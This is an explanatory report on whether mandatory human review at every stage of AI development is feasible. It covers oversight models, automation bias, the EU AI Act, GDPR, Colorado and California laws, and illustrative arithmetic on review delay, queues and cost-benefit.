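# Mandatory human review at every stage of AI development: whether it is feasible, and what it costs in different sectors

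## What human review means and where it could be required

In human review of artificial intelligence (AI), a person examines an AI system, or something it produced, and has the authority to change or stop it. The reviewer may be a radiologist looking at a scan where software has marked a suspected bleed, an engineer reading a proposed change to that software's code, or an official deciding whether the finished product may go on sale. Some review is already compulsory. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee systems it classes as high-risk. Some proposals go further and would require a person's approval at every step, from data collection to each output of the finished system.

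Human review should be defined to include the authority to intervene, because observing a system is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes this authority in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where oversight means that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The power to intervene was missing in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

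*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate. An organisation assigns particular people to it, trains them, and judges the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A nurse who happens to notice a wrong result has helped, but a hospital cannot rely on that happening.

### The stages of a system's life

There is no agreed number of stages in AI development. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists seven, from planning and design to evaluating real-world performance. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* lists eight, ending with the system's retirement.

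Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. Radiologists or emergency doctors then decide what to do, often in a hurry.

Someone has to decide what the tool is for long before it is used on patients. A reviewer of the design would want to know whether it only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, or whether a clear result could send a patient home without a doctor looking at the scan. The reviewer could also insist on built-in limits. The European Commission counted such limits as a form of human oversight in its February 2020 white paper on AI, giving the example of a driverless car that stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable. Similarly, a scan-reading tool might be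 designed to reject children's scans because its developers had tested it only on adults.

The next stage is data collection, in which the developer gathers old scans and specialists label each one as showing a bleed or not. A reviewer would check which hospitals and scanners the images came from, whether the patients resemble those the tool will be used on, and how the developer resolved disagreements between labellers. This is the first stage where "review" can mean two very different amounts of work. Approving a description of 100,000 scans may take an afternoon, while rechecking all the labels would be a large project.

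Human review can also cover the code that loads the scans, prepares them, trains the model and displays its results. A reviewer reads changes to this code to look for mistakes, such as a step that swaps left and right.

A training run is harder to review step by step. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers match the labels. A person can approve the data, type of model and settings beforehand, watch the error rate during the run, stop the run if something looks wrong, and examine the result afterwards. Nobody could usefully approve each adjustment, because a single changed number can't be interpreted on its own.

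A reviewer can check more during testing, because the model now produces answers that can be compared with the truth. The important checks are that the test scans were not used in training, and that the tool does not fail much more often for one sex, age group or type of hospital. A rule that required sign-off "at validation", however, could be read as referring to two different moments. As the FDA points out in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, AI developers often use "validation" for the tuning of a model during training, whereas in US device regulation it means objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use.

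At release, the reviewer may be an outsider, such as a regulator. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the tool's inputs and outputs, how they built and tested the model, who will use it and with what training, and how much of the work it automates compared with current practice. FDA staff review this description of the tool. They cannot check its answers for individual patients, because most of those patients have not yet been scanned.

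Those answers come once the tool is in use, the stage most people picture when they hear "human review". A radiologist compares the highlighted region with the image, accepts or rejects the finding, and corrects the report if necessary. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

Monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the tool. It is meant to find problems that no single scan reveals. One common cause is data drift. If the hospital replaces a scanner, for example, the new images may differ slightly from those the model was trained on, and accuracy can fall without any visible sign. In the version Gaube and colleagues describe, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient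 groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

Developers may go through these stages more than once. According to the Australian Government's description, a problem found at any point may send them back to the requirements, the design, the data or the model. A rule requiring approval at every stage would then apply again on each pass. Written policy, meanwhile, concentrates on the later stages. When researchers at MIT used a language model to sort AI governance documents by the stage they addressed, they found that the documents mentioned risks most often in connection with deployment and operation, rather than data collection. Requiring review at every stage would demand much more attention to the early stages than they receive in those documents.

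### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most discussions of where to place the human reviewer use three phrases: "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command". All three appear in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission.

The group defined *human-in-the-loop* as the ability of a person to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. *Human-on-the-loop* was the ability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor it in operation. *Human-in-command* was the broader ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. In the hospital, a radiologist who must sign every report is in the loop. A safety officer who watches error rates while the tool issues results by itself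 is on the loop, and the committee that decides which patients the tool may be used for is in command.

In its definition of the first form, the group wrote that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This bears directly on any universal mandate, because the group gave the strictest form of oversight its official European definition and still did not think it suitable for general use. The guidelines offered no figures to support this view, so it is an expert panel's judgement, and later evidence has to show how widely it holds.

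Usage has shifted a little since. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes in-the-loop oversight as a person approving each decision before anyone acts on it, which is narrower than having the capability to intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise treats people on the loop as supervisors who step in only when necessary, and drops the reference to design. The narrower senses suit a discussion of mandatory rules better, because an inspector can check whether a person approved a decision but would find it difficult to tell an unused capability to intervene from no oversight.

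In machine learning, "human in the loop" typically covers people who label data or review a model during training and evaluation as well as in operation, according to *Human In The Loop*, from the engineering association IEEE. A company can therefore truthfully say that its product has "humans in the loop" even if no person sees any decision the product makes about a customer.

The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), still presents the three forms as different ways of dividing responsibility according to context and level of risk. Regulators have also begun to consider how much the software does on its own. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, though it proposes no change in policy. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of the FDA paper's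 two risk scales runs from software that only informs, through software that directs an action, to software that acts under supervision and then software that acts fully autonomously.

### Approving stages, approving outputs, and reviewing on request

"A human must review the AI" can describe at least three rules, and the two sides in debates about feasibility often misunderstand each other because they have different rules in mind.

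*Stage approval* requires a sign-off before a project moves to its next step. *Output approval* puts a person in the loop, who must clear each result before it takes effect. *Review on request* lets the result take effect at once, and a person reviews it only if someone affected asks. The Commission's 2020 white paper gives an example of each of the last two. Only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits, while software could refuse a credit card application as long as human review was possible afterwards.

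The rules create very different numbers of reviews. Suppose that hospitals together run the CT tool on a million scans a year, that one patient in a hundred asks for a second look, and that the developer takes four new versions a year through all seven stages of the tool's life. These round numbers are illustrative. The table includes a fourth arrangement, the *sampling audit*, in which a person checks a chosen fraction of outputs, here 2%.

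| Rule | How to count the reviews | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stage approval | stages × versions (7 × 4) | 28 |
| Review on request | outputs × share contested (1,000,000 × 1%) | 10,000 |
| Sampling audit | outputs × share sampled (1,000,000 × 2%) | 20,000 |
| Output approval | every output | 1,000,000 |

Output approval requires about 36,000 times as many reviews as stage approval, and the gap widens as more hospitals adopt the tool. With ten times as many hospitals, output approval would require ten million reviews, while stage approval would still require 28.

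The number of reviews does not determine how many hours they take, since one stage approval may occupy a team for months while a radiologist may need only minutes for a scan. The top figure also depends on what counts as a stage. If every change to the code needs its own approval, 28 can easily become thousands. For an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps on its own, such as editing files and running commands, "human review" could mean approving the finished work once or approving each of several hundred commands. Regulators can also reduce the number. Under an FDA "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer describes intended modifications in advance and, once the agency has authorised the plan, can make them without a new submission for each.

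The rules also catch different faults. Stage approval can stop a tool whose training data left out a whole group of patients before it harms anyone, but it cannot catch an error on a single unusual scan once the tool is in use. A radiologist who approves outputs may catch that error but never notice that the tool does worse for women, because such a pattern appears only across many cases. Review on request depends on the affected person knowing that there is something to contest, and the EDPS notes that people are not always aware that an automated system has made a decision about them. It also happens after the decision, which can be too late. A bank can reverse a wrong refusal of a credit card, but a patient sent home with an undetected bleed may die before requesting a review.

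### How a review can fail

A human reviewer may not catch the system's errors. The best-known reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees no bleed on a scan might still accept the software's report that one is highly probable, assuming that it detected something too faint for the eye. A radiologist might also check a scan too quickly because the software hasn't marked anything on it. The EDPS cites an experiment with mammograms in which radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

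Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse. According to a law firm's summary, *A Relaxing 2026?* (Mondaq, 2026), the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software reflects the view that automation bias is a greater risk when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. A rule that requires more reviews without adding reviewers could therefore increase that risk. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, even if a person signs off at the end.

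Two measures describe how well a reviewer performs. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI system's errors that the reviewer detects and stops. A *wrongful override* is the reviewer's rejection of a correct output. Both measures are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would be useless. For example, if a tool misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist corrects 40 of those errors, the catch rate is 80%. If the radiologist also rejects 19 of the 950 correct readings, the wrongful override rate is 2%. The 10 missed errors and 19 new ones make 29 in total, so review reduces errors by 42%, much less than the catch rate alone would suggest.

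Whether mandatory review is practical and worth its cost therefore depends on two empirical questions: whether people can complete the required reviews in the time available, and whether they stop enough of the system's errors without adding too many of their own.

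## Arguments for a reviewer at every stage, and what the law requires

Supporters of universal review argue that people notice errors that machines miss, and that a reviewer who finds a fault in the data or the design prevents it from affecting every later output. They also argue that somebody should answer for each decision, that anyone judged by a machine deserves a hearing from a person, and that people should keep the power to stop a system.

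These arguments support different rules. Concern about faulty data supports stage approval, for example, but review on request could satisfy the right to a hearing. Someone has a reason to require a reviewer at every stage only if they think nearly all of the arguments apply to every kind of system.

### Catching errors early and late

A person often has information that the software lacks. A manager might know that a warehouse worker's low productivity score covers a week when the conveyor belt was broken. California's legislature took up a bill on automated dismissals in 2026. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's purpose as "human oversight and independent corroboration" of decisions that affect workers' livelihoods. Looking for corroborating evidence would bring the manager's knowledge into the decision.

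Human review also takes time, which is the main objection. A reviewer with half a minute per case doesn't have time to do more than reread the software's conclusion. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, used Gmail as an example, pointing out that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule and that people may not be good at judging whether to ban an account (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

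Early review avoids some of this problem. The CT tool that looks for bleeding in the head was trained on scans labelled by specialists. If they consistently missed small bleeds close to the skull, the tool will probably miss them too, in every hospital that uses it. One reviewer could correct the labels before training, whereas afterwards each radiologist would have to catch the same mistake separately.

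It is difficult for a reviewer to recognise a fault before it has done any visible damage. A missing group of patients is easy to find if someone thinks to look for it, but other faults appear only when the model is used on real cases. Some have no agreed test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at the same time. A person asked to approve a dataset as fair would first have to choose one of them. Catching a fault early is clearly valuable, but that does not show how often reviewers do so.

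### Responsibility without control

Supporters also want a named person to answer for each decision, because those affected cannot hold a model to account. A loan officer who signs a rejection, for example, can explain it, correct it or be disciplined for it.

However, the person who signs may have had little control over the result. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can blame an automated system's failure on a human who had limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

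One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Workers had also left backup valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Because the operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

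Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but Elish also points to the control room's design, managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the same pipe, and testing procedures that cut corners to save money. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recognised these wider problems, yet still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

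Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, and warns that it could recur with self-driving cars. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is, but they do show that reviewers need accurate information, enough time and real authority to answer fairly for a decision. A universal mandate would create a very large number of reviewers, and those who lacked these things would mainly be there to take the blame.

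### The right to a hearing and the power to stop

Even if software made fewer mistakes than managers, there would still be a case for a human hearing, because an employee facing dismissal might want to explain the circumstances to someone who could understand them and change the decision. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the California bill, said that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans", according to MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

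A hearing does little good, though, if the official only repeats the machine's output. Nicolas Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that such oversight becomes "procedural theater". In Spatola's research, people who got direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. Such a reviewer can be worse than none, because a falsely reassured agency may see no need for another safeguard.

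The same loss of attention weakens the argument about stopping a system, because a stop button helps only if someone recognises when to press it. Intervention can also do harm. At Three Mile Island, operators overrode the automatic controls and switched off the pumps that would have cooled the core. Even so, an organisation can keep the power to intervene at modest cost by putting a supervisor on the loop.

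### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes the broadest criticism of mandatory oversight. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found three approaches.

Some policies restrict decisions made *solely* by automated means. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. An agency can escape such a restriction by adding an official who approves whatever the software recommends.

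Other policies emphasise the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. In 2016, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green objects that people use this discretion poorly, and may follow wrong advice and override correct advice.

The most demanding policies call for *meaningful* human input, from someone who understands the system and has the authority to overrule it. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act did this. Green doubts that this approach solves the problem, because the evidence does not show that explanations of an algorithm's output, or similar aids, reliably make people good overseers.

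He concludes that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies, as a result, make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the company that sold the software can say the same. Neither then has to defend the software, and the official is left to take the blame, as in Elish's crumple zone.

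Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. In the second, the public must be able to review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For example, a benefits agency that wanted software to flag possible fraud, with caseworkers checking each flag, would have to test whether the caseworkers notice wrong flags. If they did not, the agency could not present their checks as a safeguard.

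This proposal is itself a form of stage approval. Green wants to rely less on a person who checks outputs and to require a much more demanding human review before adoption.

A defender of existing policies could reply that imperfect review is still useful. A radiologist who misses a fifth of a tool's errors catches the rest, and the fair comparison is with using the same tool without a radiologist. This is a good reply where someone has measured the difference review makes, but Green criticises agencies that merely assume review helps.

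Another reply concerns the cost of gathering evidence. Langer and colleagues describe a test in which overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected its errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the right outputs. Such studies need specialists, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. A checklist is far cheaper. An auditor can confirm that the overseer has had training and that a stop button exists, but an organisation could pass every item with an overseer who catches no errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist is inconclusive.

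Green's proposal is also designed for governments. A public vote or consultation before adoption suits a benefits agency better than a company that updates its product every week.

### The case against approval before every decision

In his 2026 essay *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, objects to universal human review mainly because it is slow. He compares it to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle and so held the vehicle to walking speed.

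According to Palmer, rules for human review tend to share four requirements. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer must have authority, competence and independence from the AI's output. He objects only to the timing, and thinks the other three should apply to the oversight system as a whole, with a quick way to contest and correct decisions. He accepts that AI can repeat the same error on a huge scale, but thinks testing before deployment, live monitoring and automatic "circuit breakers" control this risk better than having a person review each decision first.

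The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, disagrees with Palmer. In a 2025 resolution that he quotes, it says human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them. Palmer partly agrees. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, he accepts that the right control is a person who can hear the individual and change the outcome.

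Palmer offers no measurements, and the comparison with motoring assumes that the other controls work as well as brakes do. One of them, review by an independent AI model, has a particular weakness. Two AI systems may make the same mistakes, especially if companies have built them on the same underlying model. Andreas Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a theoretical paper on liability for AI errors, includes this effect in a formula for the probability that anyone can establish that a failure occurred:

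θ_eff = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)

Here θ₀ is the probability when the checker is fully independent, ξ measures how heavily the checker and the original system rely on the same model, and κ is the share of errors they have in common. With illustrative values of 0.8 for θ₀ and 0.5 for both ξ and κ, the probability falls from 80% to 60%. Palmer anticipates this problem by insisting on a "genuinely different model", but a buyer may struggle to tell whether two products really are different.

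### What EU law requires

Laws show what legislators were willing to require after hearing from the people who would have to comply, but they are not evidence that reviewers catch errors.

GDPR Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, this often means that a human reviews the decision when the person asks.

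The word "solely" leaves the gap that Green describes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to trained, competent people with sufficient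 authority.

The AI Act therefore generally requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that they approve every output. Bauer notes that a regulator can check this ability only indirectly, by confirming that a company has appointed and trained an overseer. The Commission has tried to exclude oversight that exists only in name. Under its 2026 draft guidelines, a system stays in the high-risk class if the person placed between the system and the decision cannot in fact overturn the output.

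Article 14 contains one strict approval rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act drops this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

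None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit and the administration of justice. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Bauer. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. In 2025, the technical standards for testing human oversight were still in development, according to Langer and colleagues.

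### Colorado and California

Colorado requires human review only after a decision has gone against someone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If software materially influenced an unfavourable decision, the affected person can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer needs training, access to information about the system and the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

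The organisation has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds the act's test of which systems it covers more precise than the test in the 2024 law it replaces. The 2024 law required human review of appeals where it was "technically feasible", so cost as well as technology can now limit the right. The state attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027, and these may settle how high the cost must be before a business can refuse a review.

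In other respects, the act responds to problems that critics of oversight have raised. The organisation must tell people that it uses software in such decisions and, within 30 days of an unfavourable result, must explain the software's role and their rights. If a decision leads to a discrimination claim, courts must determine how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the organisation that used the system. That should make it harder to push all the responsibility onto a reviewer. Enforcement looks modest, however. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and the legislature budgeted for an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

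California's law on dismissals is a clearer example of a broad proposal that became narrower. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a version that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools". A new bill, SB 947, followed in 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an early draft required a human reviewer to investigate independently even when software only assisted with a decision to discipline or dismiss someone.

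Newsom signed a weaker version on 30 September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other information such as personnel files and witness interviews. Without corroboration, the employer cannot use the output. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

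The law does not define primary reliance, and Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) expects most early disputes to concern what it means. An employer has an incentive to claim that the software was only one factor. The law partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

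Two other sets of California rules overlap with SB 947. The state's Civil Rights Council has regulated automated systems in employment since 1 October 2025, but CDF Labor Law (2026) describes those regulations as concerning discrimination. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which deal more directly with human review, will let people opt out of technology that replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, from 1 January 2027. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

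| Rule and start date | Who reviews | What they review | When | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (May 2018) | Someone acting for the organisation | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | When the affected person asks | If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards |
| AI Act Article 14, general rule (December 2027 or August 2028) | A trained overseer | The operation of a high-risk system | While it is in use | Systems outside the high-risk class |
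| AI Act Article 14, biometric rule (December 2027) | At least two competent people | Each remote identification | Before anyone acts on it | Some policing, migration, border and asylum uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | A trained person with authority to change the decision | Unfavourable decisions that software materially influenced | On request, afterwards | Review that is not commercially reasonable; FDA-regulated devices; many health-care and insurance decisions |
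| California SB 947 (July 2027) | A person chosen by the employer | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Before the employer uses the output | Contractors; some union agreements; some federal aerospace and defence work |
| California privacy regulations (January 2027) | A person with authority to overturn the decision | Significant decisions in which technology replaces human judgement | On appeal, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | Some hiring, work-assignment and pay decisions |

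None of these laws requires a human reviewer at every stage. The AI Act comes closest, because it also sets duties for risk management, training data, documentation and accuracy before a high-risk system goes on sale. The provider must also have completed a conformity assessment by then, but for most of the uses in Annex III the provider does this itself. No outsider has to approve the data before training begins, and Article 14 covers only oversight while the system is in use. Separate proposals would require approval before a developer trains or releases the most powerful models, but they would affect only a few systems.

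The similarity between these laws is weaker evidence than it appears, because legislators borrow from one another and a narrow rule may reflect successful lobbying as much as a judgement about what is practical. Apart from GDPR Article 22, the review requirements in the table have not yet taken effect, so legislators' expectations about workload and cost remain untested.

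## Calculating the delay, cost and benefit of review

Simple arithmetic can show how much delay a review rule would cause, and when preventing errors is worth that delay. The numbers in these calculations are illustrative unless they come from a source. The illustrative numbers don't measure how long real reviews take or how many errors reviewers catch, but the calculations show how much the results depend on both.

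### How much faster a project can go

Suppose a software project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them doing the work and 10 reviewing it. If AI does the work twenty times faster, the 90 days shrink to 4.5. Review still takes 10 days, so the project takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times faster. Even if AI did the work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could be at most ten times faster.

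This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a fraction *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up *S* is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the example, *f* is 0.9 and *s* is 20. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10.

Review delays the project by ten days both before and after AI is introduced. Few people would have complained about that delay when it was a tenth of the project's length, but with AI it rises to 69%. A company under pressure to move faster therefore has more reason to cut review as its AI improves.

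The speedup depends heavily on how much of the original time was spent on review. If AI makes everything except review twenty times faster, a project that was 1% review runs 16.8 times faster, while one that was 30% review runs only 3 times faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that each step waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, points out that real projects rarely work this way, because their duration depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. A reviewer can check one part of a program while the AI writes the next, and two reviewers can work at the same time. But a faster AI may save no time if its work was already finished before a scheduled review. Stage approval is the rule most likely to cause the full delay, since the next stage can't begin until someone approves the previous one.

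The law also assumes that the project stays the same size. If a company uses AI to write ten times as much code, its reviewers have ten times as much to read. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models human effort as proportional to the number of decisions in a task. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Where software can do the checking, as with code that has good tests, people spend less effort on each decision. But they still have to specify what they want when the AI can't predict it, so unless the work is routine, their effort keeps growing with the size of the task.

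Long tasks give people a reason to check an agent's work along the way. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. For an 80% chance of no mistakes between checks, someone would have to check the work every 22 steps. If the agent got 99.9% of steps right, a check every 223 steps would be enough. Approving every step would be far more review than this target requires, and the excess grows as agents become more reliable.

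### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Amdahl's law counts the time a review takes but not the time an item spends waiting for a reviewer, which can be much longer. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and reviews that vary randomly in length. If the reviewer can handle *μ* items a day on average and *λ* items arrive, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is:

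W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day, this gives:

| Items arriving a day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to clear an item | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | More than all of it | No limit | Grows by 2 a day |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, the workload grows by less than a fifth but the delay quadruples, because the reviewer has little spare time left to catch up after a busy morning. At 12 arrivals a day the reviewer never catches up, and the backlog reaches about 100 items after 50 working days.

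A second reviewer on the same queue would cut the average time at 12 arrivals to about 0.16 days, or about an hour and a quarter in an eight-hour day. A backlog may therefore only mean that an organisation has too few reviewers. Review becomes impractical where qualified people are scarce, or where the AI's output grows faster than anyone can hire and train them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if review capacity is fixed and demand grows at a steady rate, the share of items that people review must eventually fall at the same rate to keep the backlog bounded. If submissions double every year, the share halves every year. An organisation that had to review everything would have to hold back the items its reviewers could not get to.

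Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add the time people spend repairing errors that slipped through. In their formula, the average wait before a review begins is the product of three terms:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use, *m* is the average time a person spends on each item, and *v* measures how much that time varies. More variation makes waits longer, because one very long item delays everything behind it.

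In one of their illustrations, a person takes an hour to do a task without AI. With AI, the person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes more than two hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the occasional long repair increases the average wait unless the team is already busy. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

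They also calculate which drafts a reviewer should check when time spent on one delays the others. As the queue grows, each check delays more drafts, so it makes sense to check only the riskier ones. In another example, a rise in the number of risky drafts raises the threshold for checking from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A reviewer could then let through a draft with a 30% chance of error without being lazy or biased. A mandate could forbid skipping drafts, but without more staff the reviewer would have to spend less time on each.

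### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes plus the cost of carrying it out. For a single output:

e × c × H > (1 − e) × w × K + R

The left side is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches the error, times the harm avoided. The right side is the loss from correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, plus the cost of the review. The table applies the formula to software that sorts customer messages and to the CT tool. Both use the error and review rates from the earlier example of 1,000 scans, so only the amounts of money differ.

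| Symbol | Meaning | Customer message | Head scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | Share of AI outputs that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
| c | Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| H | Harm avoided by catching one error | $2 | $10,000 |
| w | Share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects | 2% | 2% |
| K | Harm of one wrongful override | $1 | $500 |
| R | Cost of one review, including delay | $0.50 | $20 |
| e × c × H | Expected benefit | $0.08 | $400 |
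| (1 − e) × w × K + R | Expected cost | $0.52 | $29.50 |

With the same reviewer working equally well, review loses 44 cents per message and gains about $370 per scan. Reviewing the messages would be justified only if an error cost about $13 instead of $2.

Reviewing the message-sorting software itself can still be worthwhile. Suppose it handles a million messages a year, and a new version has a 20% chance of containing a fault that would misdirect 100,000 of them, causing $2 of harm each. A reviewer with a 30% chance of finding the fault before release would prevent an average of $12,000 in harm, so a $5,000 review would be worth its cost. Checking every message would cost $500,000 and prevent $80,000 in harm.

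Review also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the CT tool misread only 1% of scans, it would make 10 errors in 1,000. The radiologist would catch 8 of them but wrongly reject about 20 correct readings, so the total number of errors would rise from 10 to about 22. With these figures, review would still save $80 a scan and cost about $30, because a missed error costs twenty times as much as a wrongful override. Review would cost more than it saved only if the tool's error rate fell below 0.37%, or one scan in 267. If each missed error did $1 million of harm, review would be worthwhile down to an error rate of about one in 27,000.

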